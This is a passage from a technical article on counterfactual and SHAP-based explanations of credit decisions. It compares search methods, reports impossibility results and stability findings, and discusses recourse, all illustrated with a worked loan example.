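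SHAP-C also failed unexpectedly on a fraud dataset with very few positive cases. It explained 82 percent of the cases for the linear model and 75 percent for the nonlinear one, while the other two methods explained all of them. For records with more than 12 active features, all the estimated SHAP values were zero, so SHAP-C had nothing to rank. With 7,000 sampled records instead of 5,000, the success rate rose to as high as 100 percent. Overall, Ramon and colleagues preferred LIME-C.

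A fixed ranking of features can miss a shorter explanation when the features interact. Suppose the applicant in Shanklin and colleagues' example from the previous section is 4 points short of approval. SHAP-C would remove the late payments, then the enquiries, and report both, whereas SEDC would find in its first round that correcting the card use alone is enough.

### Which values to put in place of the applicant's

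A film can sensibly be removed from a viewing history, but removing the loan applicant's income would mean setting it to zero, which would make the score worse. In *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) therefore extended SEDC to ordinary data by replacing each feature with a chosen value, such as the average. They define a counterfactual explanation as an irreducible set of features whose replacement changes the decision.

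For the loan applicant, the method first replaces one value at a time with the average applicant's. The average income is enough for approval, but neither the average debt share nor the average account age is enough alone. The method then replaces debt share and account age together, which gives 48 points and leads to approval. The two irreducible sets are therefore {income} and {debt share, account age}. Adding income to the second set would also lead to approval but is unnecessary.

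Replacing one value with that of similar approved applicants gives 28 points for income, 37 for debt share and 35 for account age, all below the 40 needed. Replacing income and debt share together gives 39 points, and replacing income and account age gives 37. Only replacing debt share and account age together is enough, with 46 points.

One calculation therefore gives income as a complete explanation, while the other leaves it out. Fernández-Loría and colleagues think average values are reasonable when a manager wants to know why the system rejected an application. For an applicant who wants to know how to get approved, they suggest using the values of similar approved applicants.

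SHAP-C would find only one of the two sets based on averages. It replaces income first because income has the largest SHAP value, reaches 46 points and stops. SEDC can continue after finding the first set and list both.

The extended method also lets the lender decide which explanations to look for first. It assigns a cost to each change and ranks combinations by points gained per unit of cost. Suppose the lender sets a cost of 4 for changing income and 1 for each of the other features. Switching to the average applicant's values then gains 5 points per unit of cost for income, 10 for debt share and 12 for account age. The search starts with account age, adds debt share, and finds that combination before it tests income alone. An infinite cost excludes a feature. Fernández-Loría and colleagues mention that SHAP rankings could also guide the search, but their method does not need them.

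Because each feature has only one replacement value, the changes are usually larger than necessary. An income of €40,000 leads to approval, but €37,000 would be enough. With a debt share of 29 percent, the applicant needs an account age of three years rather than five. Once the lender has found which features to change, it should reduce the changes until the score just reaches the threshold.

### NICE and DiCE

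*NICE* (Brughmans, Leyman and Martens, 2022) combines SEDC's search with a real neighbour, the nearest record in the other class that the model has classified correctly. In each round, it tries copying each remaining feature from this neighbour and keeps the best result. One version chooses the copy that improves the score most, another chooses the one that improves it most per unit of distance, and a third also favours results that resemble the training data.

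With the neighbour from the loan example, NICE runs the model three times in the first round and chooses debt share. In the second round, adding income gives 39 and adding account age gives 46, so it stops after five runs. DisCERN reached the same answer in two runs, but only after someone had computed the SHAP values. NICE also remeasures each feature's effect after every change, whereas a SHAP ranking stays fixed during the search. When features interact strongly, an effect measured after the earlier changes is a better guide than an average over all possible orders.

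DiCE, which Mothilal, Sharma and Tan published in 2020, looks for several different counterfactuals at once. *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026) gives its objective, here in slightly different notation, as

$$\min_{x'_1,\dots,x'_n}\; \sum_{k=1}^{n}\bigl[L(x'_k) + \lambda_1\, d(x, x'_k)\bigr] - \lambda_2 \det(S)$$

*L* is a penalty for a counterfactual that does not change the decision, and *d* is its distance from the person's data, measured much as Wachter and colleagues proposed. *S* is a matrix of the similarities between counterfactuals. For two counterfactuals with similarity *s*, the determinant of *S* is 1 − *s*², which is zero if they are identical and approaches 1 as they become more different. A higher λ₂ gives the person more varied counterfactuals, but these usually require larger changes.

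The loan applicant's three single changes would make a varied set. The table compares them with the results of the other methods. Distance is the sum of the changes, each divided by its feature's typical spread, as given in the first section (€10,000, 10 percentage points and 3 years).

| Change | Score | Distance | Source of the new values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income €37,000 | 40 | 0.70 | Search over all values |
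| Debt share 26% | 40 | 1.40 | Search over all values |
| Account age 6 years 8 months | 40 | 1.56 | Search over all values |
| Income €40,000 | 46 | 1.00 | Average applicant |
| Debt share 30%, account age 6 years | 48 | 2.33 | Average applicant |
| Debt share 29%, account age 5 years | 46 | 2.10 | Similar approved applicants |
| Income €31,000, debt share 29%, account age 5 years | 48 | 2.20 | One neighbour, with Rathi's pipeline |

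All seven statements are true of the model. The €37,000 income has the smallest distance, but methods that copy whole values from averages or neighbours can find it only if someone earns exactly that much.

Brughmans and colleagues compared four versions of NICE with six other methods on 40 datasets, using a neural network and a random forest. NICE found a counterfactual in every case. SEDC found one in 78 percent of cases for the neural network and 72 percent for the random forest, and DiCE found one in 70 and 63 percent. SEDC's low figures are less worrying for lenders, because SEDC always finds a counterfactual if the model would approve a person with average values, as the model in the loan example would. The version of NICE designed to make few changes ranked best on that criterion.

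The neighbour's complete, unmodified record did best or nearly best on plausibility, meaning resemblance to real data. In the neural network test, 94 percent of such records were also counterfactuals for the random forest, compared with 68 percent of the shortened ones. An applicant who receives a short list of changes therefore faces a greater risk that those changes will no longer work after the lender replaces its model. However, returning a complete record would again disclose another customer's data.

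A newer benchmark, reported in *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), tested 14 methods on 18 datasets, including several on credit, and found that none was best overall. Among the methods that explain individual cases, DiCE was one of two that changed the fewest features, but its counterfactuals were often less realistic. Other methods stayed closer to the original record or to the training data. None of the 14 ranks features by SHAP value, and the main results for classification come from logistic regression and neural networks. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about SHAP-based searches or about the tree-based models that many lenders use.

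### SHAP values as a way to shorten a search

A lender whose model uses 20 features may not need to rank them. If each feature has one replacement value, there are only 1,350 ways to change up to three features, and a computer can try them all. With ten replacement values per feature, there are over a million. *P2CE* (de Oliveira, Valdrighi and Raimundo, 2026) uses SHAP values to skip most of these combinations.

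Their search builds up changes one feature at a time. At each point it estimates the highest score that the person could still reach by changing the remaining features, the set *O*:

$$f(x) - \sum_{i \in O} \phi_i(x) + \sum_{i \in O} \bar{\phi}_i$$

The search subtracts the person's own SHAP values for these features and adds the highest SHAP value each feature has for anyone in a large sample. If the result is below the threshold, the search skips every combination that follows.

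Suppose the lender in the loan example required 60 points and its oldest account were 12 years old. The highest SHAP value for account age would then be 3 × (12 − 6) = 18. The applicant's own value is −12, so changing only account age could raise her score to at most 26 + 12 + 18 = 56. This is below 60, so the search can rule out all such changes without running the model.

de Oliveira and colleagues compared this method with DiCE and with MAPOCAM, an earlier search that it builds on. For each dataset and model, they explained 50 unfavourable predictions. The table shows the average time and the percentage of counterfactuals that an outlier detector judged unrealistic, for the two credit datasets.

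| Data and model | MAPOCAM | P2CE | DiCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, gradient boosting | 2.2 s, 4% | 0.9 s, 4% | 0.2 s, 20% |
| German Credit, neural network | 49.6 s, 14% | 9.3 s, 5% | 0.2 s, 20% |
| Taiwan, gradient boosting | 8.0 s, 13% | 0.5 s, 6% | 1.0 s, 83% |
| Taiwan, neural network | 118.5 s, 11% | 0.8 s, 1% | 0.3 s, 93% |

P2CE scored within 0.02 of MAPOCAM on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the average size of the changes, the largest change and the number of changes. DiCE scored 0.14 to 0.24 worse than MAPOCAM. In an example from census data, two of DiCE's four suggestions involved working 97 hours a week. In a separate test with a single measure of distance, P2CE found smaller changes than NICE, although NICE was faster.

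The outlier comparison somewhat favours P2CE, because P2CE rejects unrealistic candidates with a detector closely related to the one used in the comparison. DiCE's running time depends heavily on the version. Brughmans and colleagues found that a version without access to the model's gradients averaged more than two minutes per explanation for neural networks, while de Oliveira and colleagues used a version with a genetic algorithm, which usually took a fraction of a second. A lender should time these methods on its own model.

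The estimate of the highest reachable score is exact for the linear loan model, but not for models with interactions, where changing one feature can alter the SHAP values of the others. The formula leaves out this effect, which de Oliveira and colleagues expect to be small when only a few features change. They acknowledge that errors in the SHAP values can make the search skip valid counterfactuals. The applicant may then miss an easier route to approval, but the search cannot return a false counterfactual because it runs the model on every candidate first.

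## Testing whether the explanation is true of the decision

A lender can test a counterfactual by running the model again on the altered data. A list of reasons ranked by SHAP value is harder to test, because it is less clear what would make it false.

### Reasons that never affected the decision

Fernández-Loría and colleagues use small invented rules to show how SHAP values can mislead people about a decision. One of the rules works as a fraud check. Suppose a bank looks for three warning signs in a card payment, A1, A2 and A3, each of which counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. It blocks the payment if the risk score reaches 1:

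score = A1 + A2 + 10 × A1 × A3 + 10 × A2 × A3

Unlike in the loan model, a high score here is bad for the customer. A payment with all three signs scores 22. Compared with a payment that has none, the SHAP values are 6 for A1, 6 for A2 and 10 for A3. A3 never changes what the bank does, although its SHAP value makes it look like the main reason for the block. On its own it adds nothing to the score, and alongside A1 or A2 it only raises a score that has already reached 1.

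If the bank computes SHAP values for the decision instead of the score, A1 and A2 get 1/2 each and A3 gets 0, which is right. But two other rules produce exactly the same values:

| Score (the bank blocks at 1 or more) | SHAP values for the decision | What would have prevented the block |
|---|---|---|
| A1 + A2 + 10·A1·A3 + 10·A2·A3 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | Removing both A1 and A2 |
| A1·A2 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | Removing either A1 or A2 |
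| A1 + A2 − 2·A1·A2 − A1·A3 − A2·A3 + 3·A1·A2·A3 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | Removing any one of the three |

Suppose the customer can prove that the bank recorded A1 by mistake. This would not help her under the rule in the top row, but it would unblock the payment under the other two. She cannot tell from the SHAP values whether this proof would help her.

In the bottom row, A3 matters as much as the other signs despite its SHAP value of zero. Adding A3 triggers the block in two of the six possible orders and lifts it in two others, so the effects cancel out and average zero.

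### Loans and donations

Fernández-Loría and colleagues also found patterns like the bottom rule's in real data. They trained a model on loans from the American platform Lending Club and simulated a lender that refuses anyone with an estimated default probability above 23 percent. They computed SHAP values for four refusals, and the loan amount ranked first every time. Loans 1 and 4 had the same most important features, but Loan 1 had 6 counterfactuals and Loan 4 had 15, and they shared only one.

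For Loan 4, they then repeated the analysis with only the loan amount and the applicant's income allowed to vary. Each accounted for half of the refusal, and changing either one to the average would have led to approval. When they lowered the lender's limit by 2.5 percentage points, the applicant needed both changes to be approved, but the SHAP values still attributed half of the refusal to each feature.

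Another case study concerned a veterans' organisation that sends letters asking for donations. One model estimated the probability that a household would give, another estimated the amount, and the system multiplied the two estimates to choose which households to write to. For one chosen household, the average size of past gifts was part of all six counterfactuals for the decision, but it had a negative SHAP value in the model for the amount, which would suggest that it counted against sending a letter.

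This comparison is slightly biased against SHAP, because the SHAP values explained one model while the counterfactuals explained the final choice. But a lender that combines a model of default with a model of profit could easily make the same mistake, since SHAP values for the default model alone do not explain its refusals.

### What SHAP values cannot show in principle

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that no way of reading SHAP values avoids such errors for every model. They imagine someone who knows a feature's SHAP value and wants to work out how the score responds to small changes in that feature, for instance whether it rises or falls. The theorem has four premises:

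- The values add up to the difference between the person's score and the reference group's average score.
- If the model simply adds up a separate contribution from each feature, a feature's value depends only on its own contribution.
- Some members of the reference group have values outside the small range in question.
- The model could be any of a wide variety, including models that behave one way near the person and quite differently further away.

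SHAP satisfies the first two premises, and neural networks of moderate size satisfy the last. Under these premises, every rule for guessing the answer from the SHAP values obeys

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity is the rule's lowest chance of being right across all models in which the score falls, and specificity is its lowest chance of being right across all models in which the score rises. Flipping a coin gives 1/2 for both, and no rule based on SHAP values can guarantee more than 1/2 for both.

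The proof works because a SHAP value depends on the reference group's scores as well as the person's own. The model can therefore stay unchanged near the person and be altered elsewhere until the SHAP value equals any chosen number. In the loan example, suppose two lenders score account age and the reference group is one person with a six-year-old account. The first lender awards 3 points per year. The second starts at 8 points, deducts 1 point a year for the first four years, then adds 7 points a year. Both award 6 points for the applicant's two-year-old account and 18 for the six-year-old one, so account age has a SHAP value of −12 with both. An extra year would raise the applicant's score by 3 points with the first lender and lower it by 1 with the second.

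The theorem covers the worst case, and SHAP values may be more reliable on a real model, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For a simple family of curves with a random coefficient, the sign of the SHAP value gave the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time. They also trained neural networks on eight datasets, including one on credit approval, and tested whether SHAP values could predict if raising or lowering a feature would increase the output. In almost every test, the predictions were close to random guessing. LIME and other methods that use only the model's behaviour near the person's data sometimes did much better on tabular data.

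Many lenders use models made of decision trees, which this theorem does not directly cover. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for them. If a tree can be arbitrarily deep, one person's SHAP values are consistent with any pattern of scores for any finite set of other people drawn at random. Her values depend only on the model's average score and on the scores of records that share at least one exact feature value with hers. A deep tree can put each of the other people in a tiny region of their own and give them any score without affecting her SHAP values. Knowing that the tree is shallow makes SHAP values more informative about other people's scores, but having the SHAP values of several people does not.

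The proof assumes features whose values hardly anyone shares, such as exact income. But many people have the same number of late payments, so SHAP values in real credit data may reveal somewhat more than the theorem implies.

Günther and colleagues prove a similar limit for ordinary counterfactuals, because each one shows the decision for only one altered record. An applicant who is told "With an income of €37,000, we would have approved the loan" cannot infer that €38,000 would also be enough, unless they know that a higher income never lowers the score. The closest possible counterfactual is more informative because it implies that every smaller change would have failed. Most search methods cannot guarantee to find the closest one, so a lender that uses them should not call its counterfactual the smallest change.

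Despite these theorems, a lender can check a specific claim by running the model, and Bilodeau and colleagues recommend repeated runs as a reliable alternative. Checking one counterfactual takes one run, but checking a claim that something made no difference takes many more, because the claim covers a range of values. In one of their examples, it takes about 20,000 runs to have a 90 percent chance of detecting that a model is sensitive to small changes in ten features.

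### Why similar people can get different explanations

People may expect an explanation to be both useful and robust. It is useful if, whenever a person could get a better outcome by changing their data within some limit, it points in a direction that works. It is robust if a tiny difference in the data never makes it change abruptly. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that, for any reasonable measure of a better outcome, there is some continuous model for which explanations cannot be both.

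Their proof idea needs only one feature, *x*, and the score *x*². Suppose people can change *x* by up to 2 and need one more point. Anyone above 0.75 has to increase *x*, anyone below −0.75 has to decrease it, and anyone in between can do either. A useful explanation is therefore positive above 0.75, for "increase", and negative below −0.75, for "decrease". If the explanation varies continuously with *x*, it must be zero somewhere in between, where it gives no direction even though both would work.

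Because counterfactuals are useful in this sense, they sometimes have to differ sharply between nearly identical people. Suppose a model with two features refuses everyone inside a circle and approves everyone outside it. The closest approved record to a refused person's own lies straight outwards from the centre. Two nearly identical people on opposite sides of the centre would therefore be given opposite changes, and both explanations would be true. An applicant whose letter differs from a neighbour's cannot conclude from that alone that one of the letters is false.

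This problem does not arise in the linear loan model, where every refused person has exactly one closest approved record. For models where it does, Fokkema and colleagues would give up robustness before usefulness. They also suggest giving people a set of options, which can change gradually even when the single best option changes abruptly.

### One applicant, several correct explanations

Explanations can also differ for the same applicant and the same model. SHAP software often draws a random sample from the reference group to save time, and a new sample gives slightly different values. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured this variation by computing each person's SHAP values five times with the same model, each time using a new sample of 100 people from the training data. The table shows the results for two credit datasets and one type of neural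 network.

| Dataset | Pairs of runs with different leading features | People whose leading feature changed at least once in five runs |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 42.9% | 67.7% |

The SHAP values changed very little, but their ranking changed because many of them were nearly equal. A lender that monitors only the size of the changes would miss this reordering. These figures may not hold for tree-based models, which a lender should test for itself.

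Larger samples make the ranking more stable. On Give Me Some Credit, the three leading features changed in 49 percent of comparisons when each sample had 100 people and in 19 percent when it had 1,600. Hwang and colleagues also tried summarising the training data as 100 typical profiles. The resulting runs agreed closely with one another but not with SHAP values based on all the training data. For a decision tree, the three leading features differed from the full-data ones in 89 percent of comparisons, against 6 percent for ordinary random samples. Agreement between runs therefore does not by itself show that a ranking is right. Fixing the software's random seed makes it draw the same sample every time, which hides the variation without reducing it.

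Explanations can be unstable even when the prediction is confident. The network gave one German Credit applicant a 94 percent probability of being a bad risk. The leading reasons were the loan amount, existing credit lines and the loan's duration in one run, but savings, the checking account and credit history in another.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues had the same difficulty with data from Facebook. Their model selected a 34-year-old for an advertisement aimed at people over 50, based on the 64 pages the person had liked. In five SHAP runs, only Paul McCartney's page was always among the top three. The top three became stable only when the software used eight times as many samples, which took 21 seconds per run instead of 3.

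The counterfactual search took a tenth of a second and gives the same results every time, but it did not give a unique answer. The system would not have selected this user without the like for Paul McCartney, and the same was true of the likes for Elvis Presley, Neil Young, Leonard Cohen and the website Brain Pickings.

The choice of replacement values also changed the counterfactuals in the Lending Club data. With average values, one of the six counterfactuals for Loan 1 was a smaller loan, since the applicant had asked for $16,122 more than average. Fernández-Loría and colleagues then used the values they expected for approved applicants with similar characteristics. Only one counterfactual remained, an income $32,568 higher, because similar people had borrowed about as much as the applicant requested.

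Retraining the model can also change the reasons for a decision. If an equally good model would have approved the applicant, she may have grounds to have the decision reversed. Shanklin and colleagues note that organisations can exploit this variation by selecting or shaping explanations that are difficult to contest.

### Measures of faithfulness

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model behaved for a particular input, but they measure this in different ways. Shanklin and colleagues prove that three common measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders:

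- Comprehensiveness is the loss of support for the decision when the stated reasons are removed. A large loss is good.
- Sufficiency is the loss of support when only the stated reasons remain. A small loss is good.
- Infidelity is the average squared error when someone uses the stated values to predict how the score changes with the inputs. A small error is good.

The disagreement is easy to see in their earlier credit example, where a short credit history and high card use cost the applicant 4 points only in combination, late payments cost 3 and credit enquiries 2.5. Suppose the lender can state only one reason:

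| Stated reason | Points recovered by correcting it | Points still lost if everything else is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| High card use | 4 | 0 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |

Card use ranks higher on comprehensiveness because correcting it raises her score more, but late payments rank higher on sufficiency because they lower her score even when nothing else is wrong.

Comparing explanations by infidelity can give yet another result. In the loan model, the weights 2, −1 and 3 predict every change in the score perfectly. The SHAP values −20, −10 and −12 predict the changes badly if used as weights, although they correctly divide the gap between the applicant and the average.

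Shanklin and colleagues argue that whoever picks a measure must justify it by the purpose of the explanation. If an applicant will use the letter to look for errors in her file, comprehensiveness is the better choice because it shows how much a correction would achieve.

Explanation methods can be tested on artificial data with known answers, but the choice of faithfulness measure can still affect which method does best. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, ran such a test with 20 features, of which only five or six affected the outcome. SHAP assigned between 16 and 50 percent of the total weight to the irrelevant features, depending on the task. In the linear task, LIME was best at identifying the most important features, while Katakam's own method was best at ranking them all. SHAP's weights may be less wrong than they look, because at least two of the three networks fitted their training data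 perfectly, including its random errors, and may have used the irrelevant features.

### A test procedure

A lender can test an explanation before sending it, in five steps:

1. **Reproduce the refusal.** Run the original record through the version of the system that made the decision. A different score means that the lender is about to explain the wrong model.
2. **Run the altered record through the whole system.** This includes calculated features, fixed rules and any second model. If the system still refuses the applicant, the counterfactual is false. This could happen if the lender also rejects every account less than three years old, whatever the score.
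3. **Check that the counterfactual is irreducible.** Try every smaller combination of the changes. If one of them leads to approval, the explanation contains an unnecessary change.
4. **Check that each stated reason could affect the decision.** Replace the feature with values from the reference group, alone and together with other features. If the decision never depends on it, the reason is like A3 in the fraud check and should not be in the letter. An average effect of zero does not prove that a feature was irrelevant, so the lender should look for any combination in which it matters.
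5. **Repeat the SHAP calculation.** Use new samples from the same reference group, then a different reference group. The explanation fails if the leading reasons change from one sample to the next.

In the loan example, the second step shows that the applicant needed less income than the €37,000 counterfactual suggests, which testing the scoring model alone would not reveal. The lender calculated that figure with her debt share held at 40 percent. But she pays €12,000 a year on her debts, and if the lender enters a higher income as raw data, the system recalculates the share. At €37,000 it falls to about 32 percent and she scores nearly 48. She would already have reached 40 points with an income of about €34,430. The lender can still truthfully say "With an income of €37,000, we would have approved the loan", but not "you needed an income of €37,000".

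The wording also determines how many runs the lender needs. "With an income of at least €37,000" is a claim about every higher income, so the lender has to test higher incomes too, or show that the score can never fall as income rises.

For the fifth step, the lender needs a rule for when a reason is too unstable to state. Hwang and colleagues illustrate one that counts a feature as stable if it is among the top three in at least four of five runs, though they have not validated this as a safe threshold. The median applicant in the German Credit dataset had three stable features, but the applicant with the 94 percent prediction had none. That applicant's most frequent features reached the top three in only three runs.

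Five runs are also rather few, because a feature that reaches the top three in 60 percent of samples has a one-in-three chance of passing the four-of-five rule. Requiring 16 of 20 runs instead would lower that chance to about 5 percent. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor for 9,000 people, or roughly ten seconds each, so 20 runs would take a little over three minutes per applicant. That is feasible for a lender that normally has a month to answer.

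If a reason fails, the lender should first try a larger sample. If the order still changes, the lender can name the closely ranked reasons together without saying which mattered most. A reason that changes only when the reference group changes does not count as unstable, because the lender has then asked a different question. If no reason passes, the lender still owes the applicant an explanation. It can tell her which data it used and how it reached the decision, and add a counterfactual that has passed the second and third steps.

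## Whether the person could make the change

A counterfactual that passes all these tests can still be useless as advice. "Had your account been four years and eight months older, we would have approved the loan" is true, but the applicant can only wait. Researchers call it recourse when someone gets a better decision later by changing her own circumstances.

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, list four assumptions that people make when they treat such explanations as guidance:

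- Each change in a feature corresponds to something the person can do.
- The spread of values in the training data shows how hard each change is.
- The change matters only for this decision and for no other part of the person's life.
- The model stays the same over time, responds to each feature in one direction only, and has just two possible outcomes.

Every one of them can fail in ordinary lending.

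### Which features can change

The applicant can lower her debt payments by repaying a loan, but she can only wait for her account to get older. Other credit models may use features that never change, such as place of birth. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) also describes features that a person can change only by changing others, such as a credit score, which may rise with salary or savings. Debt share is similar, because the lender calculates it from the applicant's income and debt payments, which she can change.

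A lender can build these limits into its search for a counterfactual. Karimi and colleagues give the usual form, here in slightly different notation:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \text{cost}(\delta; x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta) \ge t, \quad \delta \in F(x)$$

Here δ is the list of changes to the person's data *x*, *t* is the threshold, and *F(x)* is the set of changes open to her. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, show how to write *F(x)* as rules that a computer can apply:

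| Limit | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Age | No change |
| One direction only | A recent payment on record | Can be added but not removed |
| Whole numbers in a range | Late payments | 0 to 12 |
| One category at a time | Owns, rents or other | Exactly one applies |
| Logical link | Savings account and balance | Without an account, the balance is 0 |
| Link through time | Years of account history | Age rises by the same amount |

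A search for advice should limit which features can change, but those limits can hide the reason for a decision. If a model rejects people because of their birthplace, a search that holds birthplace fixed will return income or debt instead. Barocas and colleagues warn that counterfactuals could hide the influence of race in this way. A lender should therefore also search without the limits and report any fixed feature that would have changed the decision.

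Estimating how hard a change would be takes as much care as setting limits on what can change. Barocas and colleagues point out that scaling features by their spread in the training data might lead one lender to equate an extra year in a job with $5,000 of income, and a competitor to equate it with $10,000, though neither figure measures effort. By this kind of measure, a €7,000 raise was the smallest single change that would have got the loan applicant approved, but for a nurse on a fixed pay scale it may be the hardest.

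A change can also help someone get a loan but harm them in other ways. An applicant who plans to move to a job with better health insurance would be foolish to stay in her current one just because the lender values long employment. The lender could tailor its advice if it knew about her health, family and career plans, but collecting that information would invade her privacy. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox. The lender can largely avoid it by offering several options and letting her choose, though each extra counterfactual reveals a little more about the model.

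### When one change brings others with it

Karimi and colleagues object mainly that counterfactuals, when used as advice, describe where a person has to end up but not the actions that would get her there. In their example, someone has a salary of $75,000 and $25,000 in the bank, and the lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their bank balance reaches $225,000. The counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if people save 30 percent of their salary, a raise to $85,000 also adds $3,000 to the balance, and the two together are enough for approval.

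The €37,000 counterfactual for the loan applicant has the same weakness. Someone with that income and a debt share of 40 percent pays €14,800 a year on debts. The applicant pays €12,000, so she would have to borrow more after her raise to match the counterfactual.

Karimi and colleagues calculate the effect of an action in three steps. They work out from the person's data what stays the same, set the changed feature to its new value, and recalculate everything that depends on it. Here the debt payments stay at €12,000. If *I* is her income in thousands of euros, her debt share is 1,200/*I* percent, and she gets the loan if

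$$2I - \frac{1200}{I} + 6 \ge 40$$

This gives the income of about €34,430 from the previous section, a raise of €4,430 instead of €7,000. If she needs some time to find a better job, her account also gets older in the meantime. Each of these routes takes her to 40 points:

| Route | Income | Debt payments per year | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| A raise now | €34,430 | €12,000 | None |
| A raise in a year | €33,450 | €12,000 | 1 year |
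| Lower debt payments | €30,000 | €7,800 | None |
| Some of each | €32,000 | €10,560 | 1 year |
| Waiting | €30,000 | €12,000 | 4 years 8 months |

Linked changes can also work against her. Suppose she finds a job that pays €37,000 but needs a car to get there, and the car loan costs €3,600 a year. Her debt share rises to 42 percent and she scores just under 38. Or suppose she cuts her debt share to 26 percent by refinancing with another bank, and moves her account there too. The account is now new, so she scores 34. Barocas and colleagues give a similar case, in which someone changes jobs to earn more and loses credit for length of employment. An explanation can lead to such results if it leaves out what the person should keep the same.

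Karimi and colleagues tested their method on German Credit data. For a 32-year-old man who had asked to borrow $1,938, the ordinary counterfactual amounted to waiting six years. With their method, he could instead wait one year and borrow $800 less, which required 42 percent less effort on their scale. Across 50 people who were refused credit, actions based on ordinary counterfactuals required on average 39 percent more effort than actions from their method for a logistic regression, and 65 percent more for a decision tree.

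These savings are real only if the causal model is right. Karimi and colleagues assumed which features affect which and estimated the effects by linear regression. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a later proof that nobody can guarantee recourse without knowing the full causal model. A probabilistic method needs only a diagram of which features affect which, but it makes success highly likely rather than certain.

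Wachter and colleagues deliberately left causal models out of their method because such models are hard to build and to explain to laypeople. A person checking her file for mistakes doesn't need one, since an error in one entry usually has nothing to do with the others. This defence is weaker for features calculated from other entries, such as debt share. A lender should always include links that follow from arithmetic or the calendar, because it can be certain of them. It can only guess whether a raise would lead the applicant to repay her debts faster, so it should state which assumption it made.

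### Whether the features SHAP highlights can lead to approval

A lender that lists the features with the most negative SHAP values has not checked whether changing them would help. Cheon and colleagues measured how often it would. They define the responsiveness of feature *j* as the proportion of possible changes to it that lead to approval:

$$\mu_j(x) = \Pr\bigl(f(x+a) = \text{approval} \mid a \in A_j(x)\bigr)$$

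The set *A_j(x)* contains every change the person could make to feature *j*, along with each change's effects on other features. If the loan applicant's income could rise in steps of €1,000 up to €50,000, 16 of the 20 possible incomes (those of at least €35,000) would lead to approval, so income has a responsiveness of 0.8. If her debt payments could fall in steps of €1,000, 8 of the 12 possible amounts would be low enough, so debt payments have a responsiveness of 0.67. If she needs the loan within two years, account age has a responsiveness of 0.

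The responsiveness of income depends on the range of incomes considered. It would be 0.9 with incomes of up to €70,000, although her chances of a raise would be no better. Cheon and colleagues regard their scores as upper limits because they exclude only changes that are impossible for everyone.

They used three public lending datasets: HELOC (5,842 people), German Credit (1,000) and Give Me Some Credit (120,268). They converted the features to a limited number of values so that they could try every change. For each person a model refused, they listed the four features with the highest SHAP or LIME scores. Four is the number of reasons that American regulators recommend. The table shows the results for gradient boosting, as percentages of all refused people.

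| | HELOC | German Credit | Give Me Some Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No possible change leads to approval | 53.1 | 11.8 | 11.5 |
| Changing one feature can be enough | 25.3 | 68.2 | 76.0 |
| SHAP lists at least one such feature | 17.7 | 0.9 | 56.7 |
| LIME lists at least one such feature | 6.8 | 0.0 | 58.2 |
| SHAP does so when limited to changeable features | 20.4 | 32.7 | 69.4 |

The HELOC result is less bad for SHAP than it looks, because only a quarter of the refused people had any single feature that could get them approved if changed alone, and SHAP listed such a feature for 70 percent of that quarter. On German Credit, it did so for barely 1 percent of the people who had one. Only 9 of the 36 features in that dataset can change. Leaving out the rest helped a great deal, but SHAP still missed more than half of these people. The test is strict in that it counts a list as a failure if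 its features lead to approval only when the person changes several at once.

More than half of the applicants refused in the HELOC dataset could not have gained approval through any change within their power. Cheon and colleagues suggest withholding the usual explanation from such people, because it would give them false hope, and alerting developers or regulators. A European lender cannot withhold it, because the right to an explanation does not depend on whether the person could change the outcome. The lender should give its reasons and add that it found no change the applicant could have made that would have led to approval.

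In a second experiment, on the direction and size of the changes, Cheon and colleagues left the continuous features of Give Me Some Credit as they were and examined 23,459 refusals. One person was using 99 percent of the available credit. The model would have approved this person at 66 percent, refused them at 55 percent, and approved them again below about 50 percent. For another person, with a monthly income of 4,100, the only change in income that would have led to approval was a drop of at least 581.

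Barocas and colleagues had thought it unrealistic that an actual credit model would reward a lower income. Cheon and colleagues' model was an experiment, and a lender can rule out such results by training its model so that a higher income never lowers the score. Without such a constraint, a list of features is poor guidance. Fewer than 7 percent of the SHAP and LIME lists contained a feature that could lead to approval when changed in the direction most people would expect, without a larger change undoing the approval.

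### When the lender replaces the model

Finding a better job or repaying a loan can take months, and lenders retrain their models regularly. Suppose the weights in the loan model change from 2, −1 and 3 to 1.9, −1.1 and 3. With an income of €34,430 and the same debt payments, the applicant now scores 33, and the lender refuses her again. With €37,000 she scores just under 41 and gets the loan, because the larger increase gives her a safety margin.

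Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, calculate how large the margin has to be. They consider all models that fit the training data almost as well as the current one, and look for the smallest change that the least favourable of them would still approve. For a linear model with weights θ, the altered record *x* has to satisfy

$$\theta^{\top}x - \sqrt{2\varepsilon\, x^{\top}H^{-1}x} \;\ge\; t$$

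The first term is the current score, and the second is the most the score could drop under any model whose error is at most ε higher. The matrix *H* describes how quickly the error grows when the weights change, so the margin is larger where the data leave the weights uncertain.

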